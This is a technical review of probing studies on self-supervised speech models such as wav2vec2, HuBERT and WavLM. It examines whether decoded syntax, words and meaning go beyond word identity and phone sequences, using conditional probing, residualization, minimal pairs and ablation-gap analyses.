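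The vectors were also longest for the current phone, shorter for its neighbours and shortest for phones two places away. The same frames therefore contain vectors that are perpendicular but have different lengths, which is consistent with the argument about CRV.

The phone probabilities that Shen and colleagues use in the encoding probe describe only the current sound. Any information a frame encodes about neighbouring sounds counts as unexplained unless another feature set, such as the word vector, happens to predict it. The measured contribution of phonetics therefore covers only the current phone, and adding features for neighbouring phones might well increase it.

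### When a voice is more than a shift

Shen and colleagues' regression may also underestimate the speaker's contribution, because it adds one fixed vector per speaker, as though a change of voice moved every frame by the same amount in the same direction. *Eta-WavLM* (2025) relies on a similar assumption to remove the voice from WavLM's representations. It predicts the speaker's part of each frame with a linear function of a speaker embedding, a vector that summarises the voice, and subtracts it.

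Research on voice conversion, which makes a recording sound as if someone else had spoken it, suggests that phone and speaker effects don't simply add together. Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) found in *LinearVC* that rotating the representations was enough for high-quality conversion. A rotation can change the direction of the difference between "d" and "t" as well as the position of both. A regression that only adds effects together leaves this change in direction in the unexplained variance.

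*Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2026) describes the content of each frame in WavLM-Large's layer 6 with 64 numbers, and gives each speaker a matrix that turns those numbers into the full 1,024-number representation. Across 331 speakers, the direction in which the matrices varied most was closely related to average pitch and gender. Loudness correlated strongly with one content dimension (R² = 0.72) and at most weakly with any speaker dimension. The speaker's average pitch appeared in the matrix, while the rise and fall of pitch within an utterance appeared in the content.

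Pitch is also one of the 25 acoustic measurements in the encoding probe, so the ablation gap for speaker labels leaves out some of what distinguishes voices.

How much a purely additive regression misses in wav2vec2 is unknown, but it may not miss much in CPC-big. When Liu and colleagues plotted the average for each speaker and phone combination along the second leading direction, the phones came in a consistent order for all 40 speakers, as expected if changing the speaker mostly shifts the phones together.

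## Is decoded syntax more than word identity?

A probe that only recognises words can label most of them with the correct part of speech, because many words nearly always have the same one. "Dog" is usually a noun, and "slept" is always a verb. If a layer of a speech model distinguishes these words, a linear probe can learn which of them are nouns, even if the model has learned nothing about grammar. Researchers have tried to rule this out in several experiments. The results suggest that speech models do represent some grammar beyond word identity, but most of the controls are incomplete.

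Testing a probe on words absent from its training data prevents it from succeeding by memorising words. In their part-of-speech test, de Heer Kloots and colleagues used three recordings each of 50 Dutch nouns, 50 verbs, 50 adjectives and 50 adverbs, and no word form appeared in both the training and the test set. Their wav2vec2 models still beat the baseline trained on environmental sounds, but needed more training to do so than for most other structures. The probe could still use sounds that are typical of a word class, like the "-ly" of many English adverbs.

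### A bag of words as the reference

Shen, Alishahi and colleagues (2023), in *Wave to Syntax*, compared speech models with a representation that contains words but no word order. They expected that self-supervised training might reward some knowledge of grammar. For example, when training masks "are" in "the pages of the book are torn", a network can fill the gap more reliably if it encodes that the subject is plural.

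They averaged the frames of each utterance and used two probes. The TreeDepth probe predicted the depth of the sentence's syntax tree, a diagram that divides a sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones, down to the words. The TreeKernel probe tested whether sentences with similar trees also have similar representations. The researchers removed the words from the trees and counted the fragments that each pair of trees shared. They described each sentence by its similarity to 200 reference sentences, once using the representations and once using the trees, and fitted a regression to predict the 200 tree similarities from the 200 representation similarities.

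The baseline was a bag of words, which lists how often each word occurs in a sentence. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same bag of words. A bag of words can still help predict tree depth, because long sentences tend to have deep trees and words such as "which" and "because" often introduce a subordinate clause.

In the speech models, tree depth was easiest to decode from the middle to deep layers. Adding the number of words in the sentence as an input raised the middle layers' scores above those of the bag of words. Tuning the models for speech recognition also raised the scores and reduced a drop in the final layers. Shen and colleagues concluded from the comparison with the bag of words that most of the syntactic information in speech models is "entangled with lexical representations, rather than being abstract".

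Comparing two separate scores only weakly supports this conclusion. Suppose a layer and a bag of words both predict tree depth with an R² of 0.5. The layer might contain the same information about words, or less information about words and some about phrase structure. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to give a probe both inputs and see whether it predicts depth better than a probe given only the words.

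### What a layer adds to a known word

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed this approach for text models. They train one probe on a baseline, such as a fixed vector for each word, and another on the baseline and the representation together. The result is

gain = score(word and representation) − score(word).

Suppose that 90 out of 100 words can have only one part of speech, while the other 10 are words like "sleep", which are equally often nouns and verbs. A probe given only the word gets the 90 right and guesses half of the 10 correctly, so it scores 95. Suppose also that a layer encodes the part of speech of only the ambiguous words. A probe on this layer gets those 10 right and has to guess the other 90. If it guesses 30 of them correctly, it scores 40. Subtracting the first score from the second gives −55, as though the layer were useless for grammar.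 But a probe given both the word and the layer scores 100, 5 more than with the word alone, because the layer resolves every ambiguity that the words leave open.

Hewitt and colleagues measure the gain in bits instead of accuracy:

I(layer → tag | word) = H(tag | word) − H(tag | word, layer),

where H is the average uncertainty that remains with the best probe of a chosen type, here a linear one. In the example, each ambiguous word leaves one bit of uncertainty, so H(tag | word) is 0.1 bits per word, and the layer removes all of it. Unlike ordinary mutual information, this quantity can increase from one layer to the next, because a network can make a property easier for a linear probe to extract.

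The choice of method changed the comparison between ELMo's two contextual layers. These are the results in bits, with ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline:

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

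For parts of speech, half of layer 2's apparent disadvantage disappears once the probe also has the word vector. This fits Hewitt and Liang's finding that words are harder to recover from layer 2. In RoBERTa, a text model similar to BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers, but only the information already available from the word vectors decayed. The gains for grammatical relations are much larger than those for parts of speech, probably because "dog" is a noun in nearly every sentence but can be the subject of one and the object of another.

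A text model starts from a vector for each word or piece of a word, which makes a convenient baseline. Each input vector to a speech model's first transformer layer covers only 25 milliseconds of sound, so researchers must supply the word from a transcript. An encoding probe can also control for the word, by predicting the representation from the word and then adding syntactic labels. In plain linear regression with unlimited data and the same word features, the labels help to predict the representation if and only if the representation helps to predict the labels. The two improvements can still differ greatly in size, because conditional probing measures information about grammar and an encoding probe measures a share of the layer's variance.

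### Removing syntax while the word vectors remain

In 2026, Shen and colleagues used an encoding probe to revisit the question *Wave to Syntax* raised. Their second case study covers BERT and the base and ASR-tuned versions of wav2vec2. As before, they measured the ablation gap, the rise in unexplained variance (UV), this time for the lexicon set (fastText word vectors) and the syntax set.

They first tried decoding both sets. The probes did much better on BERT than on wav2vec2, whose best layer was around the seventh. In the last few layers, word vectors were easier to decode from the ASR-tuned model than from the base model, but the difference for syntax was smaller.

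With the encoding probe, removing the lexicon set raised UV more than removing the syntax set did in all three models. But removing syntax also raised UV, even though the word vectors remained in the probe. Shen and colleagues therefore reject the hypothesis that syntax is decodable only because it correlates with words. This is compatible with the 2023 conclusion that most, but not all, of the syntactic information was tied to words.

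Both gaps were larger in BERT than in the speech models. Part of this difference may arise because BERT has one vector for each word or word piece, whereas wav2vec2 has one for every 20 milliseconds. All the frames within "dog" have the same word vector and syntactic labels, so neither can explain how the representation changes between the "d" and the "g". This variation adds to the total variance in wav2vec2 but has no counterpart in BERT, so a smaller share of variance explained by syntax does not by itself show that a speech model encodes less information about grammar.

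Tuning wav2vec2 for speech recognition increased both gaps, although the full probe left more variance unexplained in the tuned model than in the base model. Tuning had the same effect on the larger versions of wav2vec2 and HuBERT. These comparisons are more reliable than the one with BERT because the frames and feature sets are the same before and after tuning.

To see how much the two sets overlap, Shen and colleagues tried to predict each syntactic feature from the word vectors:

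| Syntactic feature | Score from word vectors |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 62.8% accuracy |
| Grammatical relation | 41.7% accuracy |
| Depth of the word in the tree | R² = 0.030 |
| Position of the word | R² = 0.012 |
| Depth of the whole tree | R² = 0.012 |
| Number of words | R² = 0.009 |

They conclude that the word vectors are not directly correlated with most of the syntactic features. But the low scores also make it doubtful that the word vectors adequately control for word identity.

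### An incomplete description of the word

An accuracy of 62.8% is low for a feature that depends mostly on the word. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% with an untrained network on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors, even though it had to choose among 45 tags. The two figures come from different texts, and an untrained network may pass on some information from neighbouring words, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a linear probe cannot extract much information about a word's usual part of speech from its fastText vector.

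The syntax set can then appear to explain variance that is due to word identity. Suppose one dimension of a layer has a fixed value for each word, whatever the sentence, and the values tend to be higher for nouns than for verbs. The fastText vectors might predict 60% of its variance, and adding the part of speech might raise this to 70%. The ablation gap for syntax would be 0.10, even though the dimension depends only on which word the speaker said. If the regression instead had a separate input for every word, it would predict all the variance and the gap would be zero.

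Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the general problem with a simulation of ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and their correlation over 120 days was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, left a correlation of 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales appeared to have their own statistically significant link with the deaths.

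More data makes such false findings more likely, because a large sample can detect even a slight leftover correlation. For a control variable with a reliability of 0.4, Westfall and Yarkoni calculated a false positive rate of 20% in a scenario with 120 observations and 76% in one with 30,000, even though the correlations were weaker in the larger one. The roughly 184,000 training frames in the speech experiment therefore do not reduce this risk. The narrow confidence intervals show that the gap for syntax is not due to chance in sampling, but they do not show that it comes from grammar.

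A stricter test would give the regression a separate input for each word, at least for common words. Syntactic labels could then help only by explaining differences between occurrences of the same word, such as "sleep" as a noun and as a verb. Shen and colleagues do not report such a test. The order of the two sets would probably stay the same, since a fuller description of the word can only explain more of the variance. The current size of the lexical contribution also depends on the number of dimensions in the word vectors.

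### Word position and sentence length

Two of the six features in the syntax set, word position and the number of words, are not in themselves grammatical properties. BERT adds a vector for each token's position to its input, so word position probably explains some of BERT's variance regardless of grammar. A speech model might also encode how far a frame is from the start or end of the recording. The overlap check shows that the word vectors predict almost nothing about either feature. Any variance these two features explain will therefore probably count as a unique contribution of syntax, unless another feature set also explains it.

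*Wave to Syntax* treated the number of words as a control to separate from tree depth, so moving it into the syntax set reverses its role. It would give a cleaner estimate to remove only the part of speech, grammatical relation and tree depths, and leave position and length in the probe.

On the other hand, the set leaves out some grammar, because it labels single words and whole sentences but not the links between words. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) tested for these links directly in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*. They synthesised speech from a collection of 16,622 web sentences with hand-made syntax trees, and looked for a projection in which the distance between two words matches the number of links separating them in the tree. The rank correlation between the two distances was 0.76 for wav2vec2-base, close to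 the 0.82 for a text model with 13 billion parameters. Neighbouring words are often linked, so word order could account for part of both correlations.

### Sentences that differ in one word

Another way to control for words is to keep them nearly constant. A minimal pair consists of an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one that differ as little as possible, such as "the hospital appreciates Claire" and "the hospitals appreciates Claire". *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 116,300 such pairs, read by a speech synthesiser in a single voice. The pairs cover 67 grammatical tasks from BLiMP, a benchmark for text models, and four tasks about meaning, with pairs like "a kettle is used for boiling" and "a hammer is used for boiling".

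Linear probes were trained to separate acceptable from unacceptable recorded sentences, using the outputs of 16 speech encoders averaged over each sentence's frames. Chance accuracy was 50%. In the best layers of wav2vec2, HuBERT and WavLM, the probes scored above 90% on syntax, 80–90% on the forms of words and around 60% on meaning. Although these three models had never trained on text, they matched or beat the encoders of speech recognisers at every level.

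High accuracy on a minimal pair does not always require grammar. In one type of task, "Even Suzanne has really joked around" is acceptable and "Even Suzanne has ever joked around" is not. If "ever" appears only in the unacceptable sentences, the probe just has to detect that word. Probes can often succeed from word identity alone. In *Decoding Probing*, an earlier study of text models, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on the same 67 tasks using fixed word vectors averaged over each sentence, which discards word order. The probe reached an F1 score above 0.9 on 26 of the tasks. They excluded those tasks from further analysis and called for strong baselines.

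The speech study compared its encoders with untrained networks, which also scored above chance on many tasks, especially in syntax. To adjust for this, the researchers multiplied each trained accuracy by twice the untrained network's error rate. An accuracy of 92% would fall to 74% if the untrained network scored 60%. This corrects for differences in sound that any network preserves, but not for word identity, because training also makes words easier to recognise. For example, a trained network may detect "ever" far more reliably than an untrained one without encoding the rules for where the word can appear.

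Success on agreement tasks is stronger evidence that decoded syntax is more than word identity. Suppose a task has equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. "The cat annoys Tim" and "the cats annoy Tim" are acceptable, while "the cat annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim" are not. Each of the forms "cat", "cats", "annoys" and "annoy" occurs equally often in acceptable and unacceptable sentences, so a linear probe that adds up separate evidence from each word can do no better than chance. A linear probe can succeed only if the representations already combine the subject's number with the verb's. Of the 18 BLiMP tasks about the forms of words, 16 concern some kind of agreement, and these are the tasks on which the self-supervised models scored 80–90%. If the tasks are balanced in this way, recognising individual words cannot explain such scores.

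The timing of the results also shows that the models combine information across words. He and colleagues probed single frames at different distances from the word that distinguishes the two sentences. In the self-supervised models, accuracy on syntax was highest 500 to 600 milliseconds before that word began. Both sentences contain the same words up to that point, so these frames must carry information from later audio, which the models can access through self-attention. That information could still be which word is coming rather than whether it is grammatical. The synthesiser might also have read the shared words slightly differently in the two versions.

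Success on minimal pairs and decodable syntax trees are separate findings about a model. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that, across 32 text models of up to 8 billion parameters, how well a probe could recover syntax trees from a model did not explain how often that model gave the acceptable sentence in a minimal pair the higher probability.

### Words that sound the same

Homophones provide the opposite test, because the sound of the word stays the same and the grammar changes. The French words "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) are pronounced the same, so a speech recogniser has to use the words around them, such as "le" or "les", to spell them correctly. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, found that the representations of recognisers without a separate decoder, a second network that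 writes the transcript, incorporate these cues. In recognisers with a decoder, most of this disambiguation happens in the decoder rather than the encoder. The need to spell such words could be one reason tuning wav2vec2 for recognition increases the contribution of syntax.

Self-supervised models, which don't have to spell anything, show some of the same ability. Many of the Dutch homophones that de Heer Kloots and colleagues tested differ only in tense or number, and the speech-trained models generally separated them better than the environmental sound baseline did. The researchers caution that speakers may pronounce such words slightly differently, in which case a model could distinguish them by sound.

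## Are decoded words more than sequences of phones?

A linear probe can decode the word "cat" even if the speech model encodes only the sounds /k/, /æ/ and /t/ and not the word itself. A frame in the middle of the vowel carries information about the current phone and its neighbours in nearly perpendicular directions, so the probe can add up the evidence for a preceding /k/, a current /æ/ and a following /t/. It will then predict "cat" unless a more common word contains the same sequence. High accuracy on words may therefore show only that the model encodes phones well, just as accuracy on parts of speech may show only that it encodes words.

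### Correlations and distances between words

Pasad and colleagues compared the representations of ten speech models with four descriptions of each word: its identity, its pronunciation, how often it is used as each part of speech, and its broad senses. "Light" was a noun in 52% of its uses and an adjective in 41%. Parts of speech and senses correlated most strongly with the middle layers of wav2vec2 and with later layers of HuBERT. But each word has the same four descriptions wherever it occurs. If a layer identifies "light" by its sounds, a weighted sum of the layer's dimensions can also match the word's parts of speech and senses. The correlations therefore don't show that the model learned anything about "light" except how it sounds.

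Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, tried to separate sound from meaning by comparing pairs of words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", with pairs that are close in meaning, such as "dog" and "puppy". To find pairs that sound alike, they counted how many phonemes one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other, and divided by the length of the longer word. "Mind" and "mound" differ in one phoneme out of four, so their distance is 0.25. Pairs with a distance of at most 0.4 counted as near-homophones, and only about one in a thousand random pairs qualified. The synonyms came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.

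In one study, researchers cut words out of LibriSpeech recordings, ran each word on its own through six models, averaged its frame representations and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of words. In every layer of all six models, near-homophones were more similar than synonyms. Synonyms were still more similar than random pairs, so the representations seemed to reflect meaning a little and sound much more.

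But cosine similarity depends on all the dimensions of a representation, so a large difference in sound can hide a shared meaning. Suppose each word's vector has a sound part with a squared length of 99 and, in perpendicular directions, a meaning part with a squared length of 1. If two synonyms have identical meaning parts and unrelated sound parts, their cosine similarity is 1/100 = 0.01. If two near-homophones have unrelated meaning parts and sound parts with a similarity of 0.6, their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 99/100 = 0.59. Yet a linear probe could ignore the sound part and group the synonyms perfectly. As in the earlier examples, the signal is decodable but has low variance. Choi and colleagues themselves stress that a representation can contain information that doesn't show up in distances.

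Real models show the same discrepancy. Pasad and colleagues used the cosine similarity of averaged frames to decide whether two recordings contained the same word. Models with similar correlations to word identity differed widely on this task. With a small trained network on top, the base versions of wav2vec2, HuBERT and WavLM scored 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95 out of 1, so all three contained the information, even though cosine similarity did not reveal it equally well.

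In *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots, 2025), groups of similar-sounding words, such as "handshake", "handbrake" and "handbook", barely clustered in wav2vec2's full 768-dimensional space or in the eight directions with the most variance. They separated clearly in eight directions fitted to tell the groups apart. Groups with related meanings, such as musical instruments and vegetables, also separated in fitted directions, with silhouette scores of about 0.5 at layer 7. A projection fitted to only 117 words could separate even arbitrary groups. But the same procedure gave scores of only 0.14 to 0.21 in the best layer of a version of wav2vec2 trained further on images with spoken captions, so it does not automatically produce high scores.

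### Subtracting the phonemes

*Do speech foundation models really learn words?* approached the problem by removing phonemes from the representation before looking for words. Its authors, Huo and Dunbar, used residualization, which has two steps. First, a regression predicts each frame's representation from its phoneme label. Then the researchers subtract the prediction and keep what is left:

residual = representation − prediction from the label.

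An encoding probe first predicts the speech model's representations from phoneme labels alone, and a decoding probe then takes the prediction errors as its input.

With one-hot labels, the prediction is essentially the average of all frames with the same label. Suppose frames labelled /æ/ average 2.0 in one dimension, and that a frame from "cat" has 2.5 and one from "bad" has 1.6. Subtracting the prediction leaves 0.5 and −0.4. Every phoneme now has an average of zero, so the average no longer distinguishes /æ/ from the others, but the difference between the two words remains.

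That difference could come from the neighbouring sounds. Huo and Dunbar therefore repeated the procedure with diphones, which combine a phoneme with the one before or after it, and with triphones, which include both neighbours. The triphone average for the vowel of "cat" is taken over every /æ/ between /k/ and /t/, including those in "scatter" and "catalogue". After subtraction, a probe can identify the word only from what distinguishes it from other words containing the same three-sound sequence.

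The researchers applied this to the base versions of HuBERT and wav2vec2, using the 5.4 hours of speech in one of LibriSpeech's development sets. They first rescaled every dimension to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then used a linear probe to classify each individual frame as one of 8,217 words.

### Naming words from what is left

Before any subtraction, the word probe had low accuracy on the last convolutional layer. Accuracy rose sharply in the transformer layers and peaked somewhat above 90%, at layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec2. Subtracting phonemes did not change this pattern, and subtracting diphones lowered accuracy slightly more in the early layers.

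Subtracting triphones had a much larger effect. Accuracy dropped substantially in most layers, and for words of three to six phonemes it dropped even in the best layers. But in the best layers it stayed well above the two earlier baselines. Guessing from a word's length is right 14.9% of the time for three-phoneme words and at most 0.4% for longer ones, and guessing from its triphone is right 50.3% of the time.

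The triphone baseline matters more because a probe that knew only the triphone could not beat 50.3%, even if the subtraction had left every triphone perfectly decodable. The best layers exceed this limit, so they must contain further information about the word. The accuracy of about 90% before subtraction already showed that the frames encode more than triphones. The subtraction also shows that this further information identifies many words with little or no help from the local sounds.

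Huo and Dunbar conclude that the models gather enough context to identify a word from any frame within it. They don't think the training task makes this inevitable, because a model could do the task using only local sounds. The masked stretches that HuBERT has to fill in can be as short as 200 milliseconds, or about three phonemes at an average of 65 milliseconds each, and its targets are clusters of single frames.

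The cross-validation may inflate the accuracies. The paper describes five-fold cross-validation on frames but does not specify that all the frames of an utterance stay in the same fold. If they don't, the probe trains and tests on neighbouring frames of the same spoken word, and it could succeed by recognising that stretch of the recording. The risk is greatest for long words, many of which occur only once or twice in five hours of speech. Testing on separate utterances would show whether the accuracies are inflated in this way.

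### Phonemes that survive the subtraction

To check the subtraction, the researchers trained a second probe to identify phonemes from the residuals. If the removal had worked perfectly, this probe would do no better than the majority baseline of 11.6%. These are its accuracies in four of the layers, as proportions:

| Layer | Before subtraction | After subtraction | After subtraction, without rescaling |
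|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, last convolutional layer | 0.46 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| HuBERT, layer 9 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| wav2vec2, layer 8 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| wav2vec2, layer 11 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

In most middle layers, phoneme decoding accuracy fell to between 0.27 and 0.29, so the subtraction removed much but not all of the phoneme information. In HuBERT's convolutional layer, phonemes became easier to decode. Without the initial rescaling, the probe sometimes decoded phonemes perfectly.

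Huo and Dunbar suggest that the frames of different phonemes have differently shaped distributions, which a classifier can exploit even after the averages are subtracted, and that rescaling reduces this problem. But this does not explain how subtraction could make phonemes easier to decode. That probably happens because the procedure uses each frame's true label. If the estimated average for "d" is slightly wrong, subtracting it shifts every "d" frame by the same error, and a classifier can use this shift to identify those frames. Even a tiny error would be enough in a dimension with little noise.

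The researchers explain the phoneme accuracy of 0.27 to 0.29 in the middle layers by how they treated words that consist of a single phoneme, such as "a" and "I". They left these words out when fitting the regression, to avoid subtracting whole words along with the phonemes, but still subtracted its predictions from them. The average subtracted from "a" therefore comes from the same vowel in other words and may not suit "a" itself. When the researchers included these words in the fit, phoneme accuracy fell below 0.16 in layers 1 to 10 of both models.

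The same policy weakens the triphone test for short words. The fit for the triphone in "cat" leaves out "cat" and uses only longer words. If a triphone never occurs in a longer word, the regression has no examples of it and subtracts nothing specific to it. When Huo and Dunbar included whole words in the fit, accuracy fell substantially for words of up to three phonemes. Words of four or more phonemes are cleaner evidence, because they don't fit in a triphone.

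Leftover phoneme information does not seem to explain the word results in the middle layers. Phoneme accuracy after subtraction is nearly constant there, while word accuracy varies considerably, so the two probes probably use different information. This argument does not apply to layers 11 and 12 of wav2vec2, where phonemes remained decodable with accuracies of 0.60 and 0.51. Huo and Dunbar report the check only for removing single phonemes, so it does not show how much triphone information remained after removing triphones.

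### Longer sequences of sounds

A frame may also encode phones beyond its immediate neighbours. In a long word such as "elephant", removing the triphone around the middle leaves the sounds at both ends, and a probe could use those to identify the word. Choi and colleagues (2026) found traces of phones two places away, even though simple vector arithmetic recovered almost nothing about them. The researchers suspect that such arithmetic underestimates what a single frame contains.

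Extending the subtraction to longer sequences would not solve the problem. Huo and Dunbar stopped at three phonemes because longer sequences are too rare for reliable averages. Even with enough data, subtracting the average for a six-phoneme sequence could remove the word as well, because such a sequence often occurs in only one word. In those cases, the method cannot distinguish a representation of the word from a representation of all its sounds.

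The amount of context the models use is consistent with the idea that they encode longer sequences of sounds. *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (Meng, Goldwater and Tang, 2025) measures how strongly a small change in each input frame affects the output at a given moment. In HuBERT's higher layers, this influence declined with distance about as quickly as in a network trained to classify phones, and much more quickly than in one trained to classify words. With only 400 milliseconds of the upcoming sound, a phone probe on HuBERT had an error rate of 12.5%, compared with 11.9% for the full recording. At 65 milliseconds per phoneme, 400 milliseconds covers about six phonemes, enough to reach the end of most words.

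However, Meng and colleagues' measure of influence sums the changes across all dimensions, so it could miss a small part of the representation that draws on a longer context. They also found that word probes had high error rates in the first few layers and improved only after the layers had taken in a certain amount of context.

Other results suggest that the encoding of words does not simply follow the encoding of phonemes. When Huo and Dunbar (2025) added a third training round to HuBERT, the correlation with word identity rose further, but the correlation with phonemes did not change appreciably. In *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025) found a consistent geometric relation between nouns and verbs and their regular inflected forms, such as "dog" and "dogs", in models tuned to recognise words. This relation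 followed regularities across many pairs of words rather than particular sounds or word endings. Tuning for word recognition may have produced it, so base models may not have it.

### Finding words without labels

Huo and Dunbar also tested whether removing phonemes helps with word discovery, the task of dividing unlabelled speech into words and sorting them into a vocabulary. They used the method from *Unsupervised Word Discovery* (Malan, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2024), which places a boundary wherever the difference between neighbouring frames peaks, on the assumption that neighbouring frames differ more at the edge of a word than inside it. The method then averages the frames between boundaries and sorts the averages into clusters, each ideally containing a single word.

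Normalized edit distance (NED) measures how much the segments in a cluster differ in their phonemes, using the same count of insertions, deletions and replacements as the near-homophone study. If a cluster contains "cat" twice and "cap" once, the three pairs have distances of 0, 1/3 and 1/3, which gives an average of 0.22. A lower value is better. Huo and Dunbar report these values for layer 9 of HuBERT, with three ways of setting the boundary detector:

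| Boundary settings | Nothing removed | Phonemes removed | Triphones removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Malan and colleagues | .508 | .463 | .556 |
| Best NED before removal | .443 | .439 | .561 |
| Best boundaries before removal | .527 | .478 | .572 |

Removing phonemes improved NED with all three settings, but the gain almost disappeared with the settings that best suited the original representation. The share of correctly segmented words also changed little, with F1 rising from .162 to .169 under the settings of Malan and colleagues. A plausible reason for the improvement is that frames change at every phoneme, and removing the phonemes makes the changes within a word less prominent. The method requires phoneme labels with exact times, which unlabelled speech normally lacks, so the researchers present the result as a test of the idea, not a practical system.

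Removing triphones made word discovery worse. Huo and Dunbar point out that some sequences of phonemes are more likely across a word boundary than within a word, so information about neighbouring sounds helps to find the boundaries. Word discovery therefore depends partly on the information they wanted to exclude.

A better NED does not necessarily mean better word clusters. Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2025), in *Unsupervised lexicon learning from speech is limited by representations rather than clustering*, gave their system the true word boundaries and represented all occurrences of each word with nearly identical vectors. Every cluster then contained occurrences of exactly one word, but NED worsened from 8.6% to 12.1%. People pronounce the same word in different ways, and NED counts these differences as errors.

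Slabbert and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They kept the real WavLM representations and started the clustering algorithm with every word in its correct cluster. The algorithm moved many words out, and the share of segments that matched their cluster's most common word fell from 100% to 81.5%. Occurrences of the same word can therefore lie far apart even in a model from which a probe can identify words. Huo and Dunbar similarly caution that their models may gather enough context to identify a word without building a representation of it that stays the same across contexts.

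### From word identity to meaning

A probe could identify every frame of "dog" as the right word even if the model's representations of "dog" and "puppy" were no more similar than those of "dog" and "spoon". Choi and colleagues (2024) showed that even tasks that seem to require meaning may need only word identity. Given only which words occurred in a set of spoken commands, such as requests to change the language, a simple classifier identified the speaker's intention with 100% accuracy. Speech models' scores of over 99% on such commands are therefore not evidence that the models represent meaning.

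Comparisons with text-based word vectors test for meaning more directly. De Heer Kloots and colleagues compared their Dutch models with fastText vectors, and the models' word-meaning scores beat the environmental sound baseline. The researchers left out pairs of recordings of the same word and compared only words with the same part of speech, but they caution that fastText vectors may also contain information about the form of words.

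Translation is a stricter test, because a sentence and its translation usually share few sounds. In *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026) trained linear probes to map a spoken sentence to a vector for its English text, and looked for the closest match among the English test sentences. An untrained network found the right sentence less than 1% of the time. For languages other than English, the 7-billion-parameter model from *Omnilingual ASR* found it 30% of the time on average, and 76% after tuning for speech recognition.

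Part of such a score can come from the probe, which may learn to link certain sounds with certain meanings. WavLM, which was trained only on English, reached 13% on the other languages. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier therefore also trained probes on all languages except the test language. The 7-billion-parameter model still scored 33%, although this probe had more training data in total. Names that sound alike across languages could also raise the score. The researchers tested this by replacing names in the text with general terms such as "the place". On the sentences that had contained names, the model still scored 31%, compared with 6% for WavLM. Other words that sound similar in related languages may still contribute.

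These results come from a model about seventy times the size of wav2vec2-base, and they depend on the recordings. On New Testament readings with a single speaker per language, the English-only WavLM averaged 48%. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier attribute this to regularities in the voice and recording conditions, which the probe can use when it is trained and tested on the same speaker.

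## How much do measured contributions depend on the analyst's choices?

If an analyst describes each word with 10 numbers instead of 100, the measured contribution of words in wav2vec2-base falls by more than two thirds, even with the same model and recordings. Ablation gaps also depend on the form of the features, what the probe omits, the scale of the activations, the regression, and the speech. Some of these choices could change which feature set ranks first.

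### The size of a feature set

To test the effect of size, Shen and colleagues used PCA to compress the lexicon set's 100-dimensional fastText vectors and refitted the encoding probe at several sizes. With 25 dimensions, the same number as the acoustic set, the word vectors kept about 57% of their full contribution on average. With 10 dimensions, they kept about 29%.

The first 10 dimensions of the word vectors add about 2.9 percentage points each, the next 15 about 1.9 and the last 75 about 0.6. The gains have not clearly stopped at 100 dimensions, so longer vectors might raise the contribution further.

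How much variance a set of features can explain depends partly on how many features it has. A linear regression on 25 features can vary its predictions along at most 25 directions of the 768-dimensional space. If a layer varied equally in all directions, 25 features could explain at most 25/768 = 3.3% of the variance, while the 251 speaker labels could explain about 33%. Real layers vary far more in some directions than in others, which raises these limits, but a longer list of features still has a higher limit.

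Compressing the word vectors does not make the comparison with acoustics fair, because the directions in which fastText vectors vary most may not be the ones that matter in a speech model. Shen and colleagues put more trust in comparing one feature set across models, which keeps the same 100 numbers per word. To rank feature sets within one model, an analyst could compress all of them and plot each gap against the number of dimensions. A ranking would be more convincing if it held at every size rather than only at the sizes the analyst chose.

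### Probabilities, labels and spectral detail

Shen and colleagues also compared two versions of the phonetic set, one using phone probabilities and the other using one-hot labels derived from them. The probabilities explained more of the variance and were easier to decode.

One-hot labels lose differences in probability between frames. Suppose four frames have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 for "d", and one unit of the layer (one of its 768 numbers) equals that probability. The probabilities then explain all of the unit's variance. One-hot labels turn the four values into 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the regression can only predict the unit's average for each label, 0.75 or 0.25, which explains 74% of the variance. The lost differences probably matter most where one phone turns into the next.

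The probabilities come from another neural network and may also reflect how clearly someone speaks or how noisy the recording is, so a higher score does not make them a purer measure of phones. One-hot labels are better for measuring how far a layer sorts frames into categories. Reporting both versions would show how much of the phonetic contribution depends on gradations within those categories.

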